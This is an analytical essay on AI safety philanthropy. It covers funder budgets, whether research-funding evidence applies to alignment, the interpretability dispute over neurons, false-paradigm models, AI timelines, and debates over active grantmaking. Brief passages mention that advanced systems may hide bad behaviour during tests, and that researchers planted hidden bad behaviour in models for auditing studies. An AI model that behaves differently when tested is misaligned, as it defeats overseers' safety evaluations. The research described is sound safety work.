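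Two other funders are large enough to include here. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds, and Macroscopic Ventures is a Swiss nonprofit that makes grants and investments.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (technical safety, security and building the field) | $351 million | Over $1 billion (its own forecast) |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | About $350 million (estimate) |
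| OpenAI Foundation | None | About $250 million (estimate) |
| Macroscopic Ventures | About $30 million (estimate) | About $100 million (planned) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $20–40 million (its own estimate) |
| Schmidt Sciences | About $10 million | About $20 million (estimate) |
| Manifund | About $6 million | About $6 million (estimate) |

The Long-Term Future Fund probably gives about $3 million a year, though it has not reported on its payments for a long time. The Longview estimate is twice its giving in the first half of 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation estimate is a guess based on its plan to give $1 billion across all causes.

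The totals do not all cover the same work. SFF's 2025 grants included some for biosecurity, and its 2026 figure includes rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. Some money may also be counted twice, because funders sometimes give through one another. At the midpoint of SFF's range, Coefficient Giving accounts for about 71% of the 2025 total and 57% of the 2026 total. Its share falls, mainly because of Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, even though its giving almost triples.

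In the spring, Coefficient Giving (2026) expected to give about $1 billion to AI safety and preventing biological catastrophes combined. By September, it expected to give more than that to technical AI safety, security and field-building alone, and had already given more than $150 million for biosecurity. In August, it committed $352 million to the AI work, slightly more than in all of 2025.

It still says staff time is its main limit, which makes large grants attractive. The $160 million for Resolution was slightly more than the technical team gave through more than 200 grants in 2025.

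## Whether the evidence carries over to alignment research

The best evidence on how to fund research comes from biology laboratories and small defence firms. None of it concerns alignment research, which aims to make advanced AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. A funder who applies that evidence to alignment is relying on three premises:

1. A way of funding research caused certain results in biomedicine or defence.
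2. It did so through conditions that somebody can identify.
3. Alignment research meets those conditions.

Even a finding that is certainly causal may not apply to alignment research if the field lacks the conditions that produced the effect. Four of the main findings each depend on different conditions.

| Finding | Likely explanation | What would have to be true of alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Howard Hughes investigators wrote more highly cited papers | They could fail early and try again | There is time to try again, and reviewers can recognise success |
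| NIH's targeted calls drew few scientists from distant topics | Changing topic is expensive | Changing topic costs about as much |
| The Air Force's open awards led to more contracts and patents | Firms knew of uses that officials had missed, and a buyer was at hand | Applicants know things the funder does not, and somebody will use the results |
| European Research Council winners near the cut-off published no more than losers | Losers found other money | Researchers have several funders to turn to |

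If a condition fails, the finding is weak evidence about alignment either way. Doubts about whether long appointments with freedom to choose topics would help alignment researchers are not evidence that a funder's list of topics would help them more.

### What counts as success

Most of the studies counted citations or patents. Alignment funders want to reduce the risk of serious harm from AI, which nobody can measure directly because the harms that worry them most have not happened.

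Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, describes two ways in which alignment research is harder to assess than ordinary AI research. Alignment researchers have to show that a system will not do something, even under attack, rather than that it can. Safety claims also depend on the worst cases, whereas ordinary AI researchers usually report average performance.

Suppose a system passes 1,000 independent safety tests without a single failure. By a standard statistical rule, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as

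*3 / 1,000 = 0.3%*.

At a million uses a day, that would allow 3,000 failures a day. Even this limit holds only if the tests resemble real use and the system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Navaie warns that advanced systems may hide bad behaviour during tests.

Independent checks would help, but they seem to be rare. In a pilot study, Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its main claim. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and nine discussed their limitations in some depth. With so few papers, the true share citing an independent check could be as high as 28%. The test is also strict, because a new paper can rarely cite a replication of itself.

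Researchers also disagree about what belongs in the field. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers defining AI safety research as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, but finds that researchers often treat some of this work as marginal. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) adds that subfields use "alignment" in different senses, and that critics call it "safetywashing" to use benchmarks as a stand-in for safety.

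Success in aligning today's systems may not be enough. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is very worried about future ones.

A doubling of highly cited papers would therefore be good for an alignment funder only if researchers tend to cite the work that reduces risk, and they may instead cite whatever is easiest to build on.

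### Does alignment have a paradigm?

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn used "paradigm" to mean the shared assumptions by which researchers judge which problems are worth solving and what counts as a solution. Once a field has a paradigm, its researchers can do "normal science", which means solving puzzles within that paradigm. A field is preparadigmatic if its researchers do not yet agree on its basic questions, methods or standards of success.

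*Pre-paradigmatic*, an undated explanation of the research group Dovetail's work, says that people often call alignment pre-paradigmatic, especially agent foundations, the theoretical study of agents and their goals, but that researchers broadly agree on which phenomena need explaining. Open Philanthropy also used the word in its 2025 call when discussing research towards a theory of how AI systems behave, and warned that such research often takes many years or even decades to produce useful techniques.

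*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) partly disagrees, arguing that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network's internal parts produce its answers, has "begun to congeal into a genuine field". The evidence includes survey papers, a workshop at a major conference, and principles and methods that many researchers share, though disputes about method remain.

The new Alignment Journal may be another sign that the field is settling. It pays its reviewers and publishes a summary of the reviews with every paper. These summaries could be better evidence than arguments about Kuhn, because they may show whether reviewers from different backgrounds agree about a paper.

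The evidence probably carries over better to some parts of alignment research than to others. But even in interpretability, one of the more settled parts, researchers disagree about what they should study.

### The dispute over neurons

A neural network contains many simple units called neurons, whose activity depends on the input. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts to represent than neurons uses the same neurons to represent unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore trained a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and studied that model instead of the neurons.

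In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued, as a working hypothesis, that researchers had misread the evidence for this view. Cammarata had helped to find some of that evidence and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Cammarata attributes the tangled look of neurons in an early image model to weak tools and faults in the model's design. From preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, but says the figure depends on what counts as one job. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

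Other researchers also returned to neurons. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had reported that neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model's computations as sparse autoencoders. In a sparse description, only a few units matter at a time. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, found that switching off about 92% of the neurons in the specialised parts of one model, while keeping the most active, increased its prediction error by only 2.9%.

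*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In all four families of conventional models it tested, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token (a word or part of a word). The falling share supports the claim that neurons are sparse, but anyone following the whole computation in the largest model would still have to consider about 286,000 neurons per token.

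Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, used another measure in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). They looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

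Other critics question the tests. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that one original aim of interpretability was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so it matters which texts researchers use to test the neurons. A convincing explanation may also be false. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes how several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks that have random settings and have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Tigges and colleagues did compare neurons with random directions in the network, a useful check for this problem.

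These results could all be right. Most neurons in a model could have one main function while the model uses too many at once for anyone to follow, and a trained classifier could still be better at catching harmful text. Researchers therefore need to agree on which result matters most, as well as on the facts.

### Lists and panels in an unsettled field

This kind of disagreement makes a funder's list less reliable. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy asked for new ways to find the concepts, or "features", that a network represents, beyond sparse autoencoders, then the most widely studied approach. That was a sensible hedge. But Open Philanthropy also stated that features "are not easily visible" from a network's activity, which is close to the claim that Cammarata now disputes. A proposal to study neurons directly could still have been in scope, but the call gave researchers little reason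 to write one.

A panel of experts might have done no better. In 2023, reviewers of a proposal to study individual neurons would have had good published reasons to think it hopeless. A panel meeting today might be too enthusiastic, since the neuron results are only weeks or months old.

Alignment researchers' private information is also less reliable. A biologist learns to distrust hunches that keep failing in the laboratory, but an alignment researcher may go years without a clear failure. Letting researchers choose their own topics avoids the funder's mistakes but does not improve the researchers' judgment.

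### How a false paradigm survives

*Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences*, by the economists George Akerlof and Pascal Michaillat (2018), models how a whole field can stay wrong. In the model, each scientist follows one of two paradigms, one of which describes reality better. Tenured scientists decide who else gets tenure, and they favour candidates who share their paradigm, a bias called homophily. The field's "power" is the probability that judges without this bias would deny tenure to a follower of the false paradigm.

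A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a share *x* of senior researchers follow the better paradigm, and new candidates follow the two paradigms in the same proportions. Unbiased judges would pass every candidate from the better paradigm and reject a share *p* of the others, so *p* is the field's power. Actual judges also reject a share *h* of the remaining candidates from the paradigm they do not follow. The pass rates are

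*better paradigm: 1 − h(1 − x)*

*false paradigm: (1 − p)(1 − hx)*.

The better paradigm gains ground only if its pass rate is higher, which requires

*x > (h − p) / (h(2 − p))*.

If *h* is 0.3, the thresholds are as follows.

| Power | Share of senior researchers the better paradigm needs in order to grow |
|---|---|
| 0 | More than 50% |
| 0.1 | More than 35% |
| 0.2 | More than 19% |
| 0.3 or higher | Any share above zero |

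In Michaillat's model in *The Persistence of False Paradigms in Low-Power Sciences*, a lack of evidence can prevent the adoption of better theories, although people commonly assume it only delays it. When a science has no power to tell which paradigm is better, the majority wins whether or not it is right. With a power of 0.1, the evidence slightly favours the better paradigm, but that paradigm still dies out if it starts with the support of 30% of senior researchers.

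Akerlof and Michaillat conclude that once a false paradigm prevails in this way, only an increase in power can start moving a field towards the truth. In the simplified version, a funder could also help the better paradigm recover by funding more of its followers. But the funder would have to know which paradigm was better, and the evidence doesn't reliably show this when power is low.

*Beetles*, an earlier paper by Akerlof and Michaillat, explains that power depends on the available evidence and the norms about what judges should consider. It also applies the argument to hierarchical organisations, where the same bias can fill the top posts with people who hold the wrong view. A foundation whose staff hire and fund people who think as they do could have this problem as easily as a university department.

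The model fits alignment only loosely. Researchers can publish on online forums or work for companies without winning anything like tenure, and there may be many competing approaches, none of them good enough. Senior researchers also sometimes abandon a view they helped to establish, as Cammarata did.

One way to make it easier to tell which methods work is to run tests with known answers. Shone and Dunlap studied models that researchers had trained to behave badly in hidden ways, and found that examining neurons helped an auditor discover the behaviour. A funder could give the same models to teams using neurons and teams using sparse autoencoders, without first deciding which approach is right. Success on these models would not guarantee that either method could find behaviour that nobody had planted.

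### Researchers and the cost of switching

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* cites an early estimate of 300 full-time technical AI safety researchers. Many more people now want to enter the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to the training programme MATS rose about 20-fold in three years, and that admission is now nearly as competitive as at Harvard.

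The field therefore has many willing beginners, but experienced researchers take longer to develop. HHMI could choose scientists who had already done years of independent work. An alignment funder that copied its approach would have far fewer track records to judge by and would have to rely more on guesses about researchers' promise.

Changing topic probably takes much less money in alignment research than in biomedicine, where Myers estimated that even a modest move takes a fourfold increase in funds. Many alignment experiments need only an open model and rented computers. Eighteen days after Tigges and colleagues released their paper, the group inneratom-ai published tests of 23 models in its first post on the forum LessWrong. Open Philanthropy also reported seeing many researchers switch into safety and do useful work, though it gave no numbers.

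AI systems make it even easier for newcomers to start by doing much of the programming. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks these systems can complete with 50% reliability. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that this length is about 20 times greater for tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check than for METR's usual tasks. A newcomer may still need years to learn which experiments are relevant to the risks from future systems, because such judgments are hard to check.

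Using a targeted call to get AI researchers to switch topics should therefore cost less than Myers's figures suggest. But if switching is easy, researchers who spot a neglected problem can also take it up without a special call. The main exception is work that requires training the largest models. According to Transformer, training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which university computer science departments are not set up to provide.

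### Few funders and powerful companies

Alignment researchers who are refused a grant have few other funders to try, since most of the field's philanthropic money comes from Coefficient Giving. Winning a grant may therefore make more difference in alignment than the European near-miss results suggest. A mistake in the largest funder's priorities would also affect more of the field than a similar mistake by one NIH institute.

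Peer review may not be fully independent of funders. The Alignment Journal's advisory board includes Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Tsimerman, who both have Coefficient Giving's support for new organisations. Some overlap is hard to avoid in a small field and does not imply that anyone's judgment is biased, but it makes funders and reviewers more likely to share blind spots.

AI companies offer researchers another source of money and far more computing power. People at Goodfire and Anthropic have conducted much of the neuron dispute, so company research helped establish the standard view and then challenge it. Companies can also adopt a successful method immediately, much as the Air Force could.

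The disadvantage is that companies may draw researchers towards problems with their current products, even when a philanthropic grant leaves the topic open. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruism, the movement behind much AI safety work, has grown too close to AI companies. If so, researchers whose funders let them choose their own topics may still avoid questions that are awkward for the industry.

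### Is there time?

Howard Hughes investigators pulled ahead of comparable NIH scientists only after four to five years. On that timetable, an alignment researcher who received a similar appointment in December 2026 would pull ahead in about 2031.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to transform research well before then. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI.

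Their view had changed a lot in three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by November as much as they now believe it has. A funder that tied the length of its grants to these forecasts might have to revise its policy before the first grants ended.

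In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks people are changing their forecasts too quickly. METR's estimate concerns AI research, and Tadepalli argues that it provides no evidence on how quickly AI will then surpass experts in other fields. Extra computing power for experiments may also explain about as much of the acceleration as help from AI does. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI made their work up to 12 times faster, but Tadepalli calculates that OpenAI researchers' answers to a different question imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

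Another sceptic, Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, doubts that self-improving AI will suddenly take off. But some of the slower timelines are still short by the standards of research funding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Suppose an exploratory grant produces twice as much useful research as a safe one, but takes five years to do so, while the safe one produces its research within a year. Suppose also that research by people has no value once AI can replace them. The exploratory grant is better only if there is more than a 50% chance that AI still won't be able to replace human researchers in five years. A funder who puts that chance at 70% would expect 1.4 times as much useful research from the exploratory grant as from the safe one. A funder who accepts the AI Futures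 Project's forecast would choose the safe grant.

Both assumptions probably make the exploratory grant look worse than it is. AI systems could build on earlier human research, and people could use that research to check what the systems produce. The delay may also be shorter in alignment, because AI experiments are quick, while biologists can spend a whole PhD getting one publishable result. If alignment research moved four times as fast, a delay of four to five years would shrink to little more than one.

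Theoretical work may not speed up as much, though Open Philanthropy thought in 2025 that there might still be enough time for it to matter. Funders could reduce this guesswork by recording how long each of their past alignment grants took to produce a result that other researchers used.

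## The case for shaping the AI safety portfolio and the case for backing researchers' agendas

Evidence from other fields applies unevenly to AI safety, so people in the field argue about funding mostly from their experience within it. Some want funders to work out what the field lacks and find people to supply it. Others want funders to pick good researchers and let them follow their own plans. People on each side debated publicly in May 2026 why organisations that funders admire were still short of money.

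### Why known organisations go short

On 13 May, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) urged readers to apply for jobs at Coefficient Giving, where its author, Luke Muehlhauser, is a managing director. Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. Without that person, he wrote, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from the charity 80,000 Hours, quotes the same passages under his name. Coefficient Giving is the charity's main funder.

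Four days later the blogger Scott Alexander asked how that could be true. He named five organisations that he thought could make good use of an extra $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), where he has sometimes been a temporary evaluator. Its evaluators look into applicants for a month or two, then move millions of dollars to groups that seem good and underfunded. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving could do it too, and that if it is harder than it looks, SFF may be doing harm and should stop.

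Another commenter, Julia Wise, noted that almost all of the five groups had already received money from Coefficient Giving, most of them in the past year. Alexander's question was therefore why they did not have more. Muehlhauser replied on 18 May without discussing particular groups, and gave four reasons why a group his colleagues rate highly might still have a gap in its budget.

| Reason for the gap | Would more grantmakers help? |
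|---|---|
| The group wants to depend less on Coefficient Giving, and other money is scarcer | No |
| More spending would do some good, but less than Coefficient Giving's bar requires | Probably not |
| The group's needs grew after its last grant, and staff cannot recheck every grantee every few months | Yes |
| The group is waiting for staff to consider a renewal or expansion | Yes |

Only the last two reasons describe a shortage of staff. The bar is a judgment that the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. That judgment could be right even about an excellent group, because the group's record shows only what it did with earlier money. Muehlhauser added that outsiders' information can also be out of date, because a group that seems short of money may have recently won a large grant.

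He wrote that he did not know many of SFF's latest grantees and had private reasons to doubt some of the others. But he expected his team's new staff to spend most of their time working out what the field lacks and recruiting founders, which as far as he knew SFF hardly did. That is a fair answer to Alexander's dilemma, because SFF's method could work well for groups that apply and still do nothing about a problem on which nobody has applied. It also changes the argument for hiring, because if new staff will mostly create projects, their value depends more on how good those projects are and less on how much money is waiting in the account.

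For the groups that do apply, the commenter Larks suggested that it would be easier for Coefficient Giving to tell SFF which of the four reasons applied to each one.

### The case for shaping the field

The first argument for shaping the portfolio is that Coefficient Giving received too few good applications, which led it to create more projects itself. Peter Favaloro, a technical grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, wrote that his team looked for opportunities it was missing and found surprisingly few excellent grants that were ready to fund. The projects Muehlhauser wants include technology for checking whether countries are keeping an agreement on AI.

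By contrast, Zvi Mowshowitz, an SFF recommender, recalls in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he struggled to find worthy applicants in 2021, but by 2025 there were more good ones than the fund could support. SFF has far less money than Coefficient Giving, so it runs out of money before it runs out of good applicants. Applications may also be plentiful on some subjects and absent on others. But a lack of applications does not prove that a gap matters, because the people who know the subject best may have considered the missing research and decided it would not work.

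Funders therefore need to know which gaps are important. Muehlhauser points to the hundreds of AI grants his organisation has made since 2015 and to what grantees tell it in private. Alex Lawsen, another grantmaker there, told 80,000 Hours that grantmaking could show you the inside of ten organisations, whereas joining a board might show you only one. Someone with that view is well placed to notice when nobody is working on something.

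It is less helpful for judging whether somebody should be shaping the portfolio. plex (2025), in *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders*, points out that the real test of these grants is whether the arrival of extremely capable AI goes well, and by then it will be too late to learn from the result. Kim (2026), in *What's wrong with grantmaking?*, writes that the major funders do not seem to have an explicit written strategy to judge proposals against. Kim bases this on conversations with their grantmakers, so Kim may have missed internal documents.

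Next, the funder has to persuade able people to do the work. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Jake Mendel, of Coefficient Giving's technical team, describes how the researcher Jason Gross asked for $10,000 of computing for an experiment. Mendel encouraged Gross to plan something bigger, and eventually gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million. The two later founded Theorem, a company that works on proving software correct, and say they would have been very unlikely to be so ambitious without the grant.

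Still, Gross had approached the funder. It is harder to find a stranger to fill a gap that staff have identified. Muehlhauser reports that much of his team's success at this has come from people outside its immediate circle, but he does not name them. Buhl, a commenter who has worked a little on helping new organisations start, thinks it is usually better to found one thing yourself than to get others to found a couple. Buhl argues that it is hard to pass on a vision and hard to find someone talented who isn't already doing something as useful.

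Finally, the new projects have to be worth the staff time. Suppose a grantmaker can spend a year either making $50 million of ordinary grants or creating new projects that use $10 million. Let a dollar of ordinary grants be worth 1, a dollar in a new project *g*, and a dollar left unspent until next year *v*. Creating projects is better if

*10g + 40v > 50*.

If unspent money keeps its full value, a new project only has to beat an ordinary grant. If the money keeps 60% of its value, *g* must be more than 2.6, and if it loses all its value, *g* must be more than 5. Muehlhauser argues for creating more projects because powerful AI is expected sooner. But a shorter timeline also means that unspent money loses more of its value and a new organisation has less time to become useful. His conclusion holds if the ordinary grants still available are poor, and Alexander's five examples were meant to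 show that they are not.

Aaron Scher, commenting on Muehlhauser's post in July, wrote that the key question was whether active grantmaking succeeds, and that he had seen no evidence to justify confidence that it does. Marcus Abramovitch doubted that grantmakers were scarce. He estimated that AI safety had about 1,400 people and 50 grantmakers, or 28 people per grantmaker. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that much of the job is bringing in people whom such a count leaves out. The reply is reasonable, but it depends on recruitment working, and Scher wanted evidence of that.

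The shortage of staff is also partly due to high hiring standards. More than 1,500 people had applied for the advertised jobs, according to a rejection email that a commenter posted in June. Muehlhauser had explained that his organisation keeps its standards high partly because managers have little time to supervise new staff. That may be sensible, but a funder that turns down most applicants could also respond to the shortage by investigating grants less thoroughly. Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient Giving grantmaker now at the Astralis Foundation, thought AI safety funders had already started to do so.

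### The case for backing researchers' agendas

People who want researchers to choose their own topics argue, as Polanyi and Nelson did, that researchers know more about their work than funders do. Funders' staff may not know enough to judge it. In plex's view, Open Philanthropy relied too much on visible signs of merit such as credentials, and needed to hire some of the rare people who can assess conceptual research on its technical merits. One of Mendel's colleagues at the organization similarly wrote that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and less useful grants in theory and interpretability, because the colleague knew those areas less well.

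But a researcher who knows more than the funder about one approach may know little about the alternatives, and has a stake in which approach gets funded. Someone who has spent five years on interpretability can judge which interpretability experiment to run next much better than whether interpretability deserves more money than theory. Researchers' greater knowledge is therefore a better reason to give them freedom within an area than to let their preferences decide how much each area receives.

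The hope that giving researchers freedom will lead to more major discoveries rests largely on the Howard Hughes study, which could not separate the effect of freedom from the effects of money, prestige and selection. For alignment, the only evidence is informal judgment. One researcher, reviewing an essay on the state of the field, thought that people with good enough curiosity and research taste could do great alignment work without trying to solve the whole problem directly.

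The claim that funders' lists share their authors' blind spots has firmer support, because some funders say so themselves, as Open Philanthropy did about its 2025 list. The UK's AI Security Institute likewise warns that some areas of its research agenda have more detail mainly because its own staff or collaborators have worked on them. Consulting outsiders helps. Open Philanthropy drew up its list with technical advisers, and MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes the preparation of a future call as a long literature review combined with the opinions of many people outside the organisation. Advisers can correct one grantmaker's mistake but are less likely to correct an opinion that most of the field holds. Researchers who choose their own topics may hold that opinion too, so letting them choose helps only if some of them disagree and can get funding.

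The last argument is that deciding that a group is good takes less time than deciding what the field needs, defining a project and finding somebody to run it. A few weeks can matter, since an applicant may be choosing between a grant and a job. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient Giving told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI company and started an organisation with seed funding from Coefficient Giving. Both had other offers, and she thinks a slower decision would probably have lost them.

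However, open funding is not always quick. Coefficient Giving approved its grant for Jacob Tsimerman's institute in far less time than a full SFF round takes. The time to a decision depends at least as much on how many people must approve the grant as on whether the funding is open. Unrestricted money helps more clearly after the award, because a group can drop a failed project without asking permission. It can also reduce administration. Another commenter on the hiring post pointed out that a funder's legal and administrative costs rise with the number of grants, almost regardless of their size, so one general grant is cheaper to run than ten project grants.

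### Easy problems and important ones

Several researchers complain that alignment funding goes to problems people can make progress on instead of those that matter most. John Wentworth (2024), in *The Field of AI Alignment*, explains how this could happen even if nobody intends it. He imagines two beginners, Alice and Bob. Alice works on how to get an AI system to reveal what it knows, even where its overseers cannot check the answer. After a few months she correctly sees that she is making no progress, and she changes subject or loses her funding. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other, gets small but tangible results, and keeps his funding. Funders can easily see that Bob is making progress, but not whether his work will help prevent a catastrophe.

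The effect could be strong. In a made-up example, 100 people start on hard problems and 100 on easy ones, and each year half of the first group and a tenth of the second leave. After three years, about 12 people are left on the hard problems and 73 on the easy ones, so the share working on hard problems has fallen from 50% to about 15%.

Wentworth admits that in this model the easy problems could be the right ones, but he mostly assumes they are not and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. A critical reviewer of his essay replied that much of what he complains about is correct prioritisation, because working on an important problem achieves nothing if you cannot make progress on it. The disagreement is about whether solving today's easier problems will help with the harder ones later, and a funder cannot settle that by counting results on the easier ones.

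Wentworth thinks researchers avoid hard problems even when left to themselves, so giving them more freedom would leave much of that avoidance in place. In his account, someone considers the central difficulty, sees nowhere to start, and turns to something easier within seconds. He would recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc, who he thinks can see where to start, and let them form a community largely separate from the existing field. This would also shape the field, through the choice of people instead of topics. Coefficient Giving's support for Tsimerman's plan to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety is a similar approach.

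The review by plex criticizes particular funding choices. It argues that Open Philanthropy put too much into testing models, interpretability and academic work that could not scale to superintelligence, and it endorses the researcher Rohin Shah's request for more funding of alignment itself. Shah had welcomed the 2025 call but was disappointed that so little of it concerned how to build systems that do what their developers intend. He also acknowledged that companies are better placed to do much of the work he wanted, because it needs nearly the most advanced models and a lot of computing power. A funder might reasonably leave such work off a list meant mainly for academics, though Shah thought academics should try it anyway. His complaint was about what the list contained, so a better list could address it.

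### Three decisions

When an established group with a strong record asks for general support, the funder can save staff time and leave the choice of topics to the group, because the record is good evidence that the group knows better than the funder what to do next. The record is weaker evidence if the group wants to move into an unrelated area or grow to several times its size. The funder can still offer ideas. While at Coefficient Giving, Hazell suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy add a fellowship to its research. The institute had already considered one, and his advice and a grant led it to go ahead.

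A newcomer with an unfashionable theory has no such record, and other funders may already have said no. Here the deciding premise is that funders share blind spots, because it determines how much those refusals reveal. Suppose that one in ten such theories deserves money. A funder that understands the subject might reject 90% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. After its refusal, the chance that the theory is good falls to

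*(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 2.4%*.

A funder that judges by credentials might reject 90% of good and bad proposals alike, so even five such refusals would leave the chance that a proposal is good at 10%. Before relying on other funders' decisions, a grantmaker should therefore find out whether any of them had someone who could follow the theory. If none did, a small six-month grant, chosen by a researcher who can follow it, would be a reasonable bet. To avoid losing another researcher like Alice, the funder could ask the grantee for a clear account of what she tried and why it failed, and count a good account as a result.

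The third case is a body to audit AI companies. The field needs one, but nobody has proposed it, so open applications cannot help. The decision depends on whether the funder can recruit a capable leader without taking that person away from equally valuable work. Kim warns of one risk, that a grantmaker will persuade someone to apply and then have to turn them down as unsuitable.

Kim would publish a detailed design for the project and invite people to apply to carry it out. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, already does something like this. It pays $1,000 for an idea it publishes and $10,000 for a full proposal, and the author does not have to lead the project. An open competition to run the auditing body would show whether there are good candidates whom the grantmakers have never met. But an auditor also needs access to companies, which a grant cannot guarantee. The funder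 should ask companies for access before it recruits anyone, because even an excellent founder will have little to audit if they all refuse.
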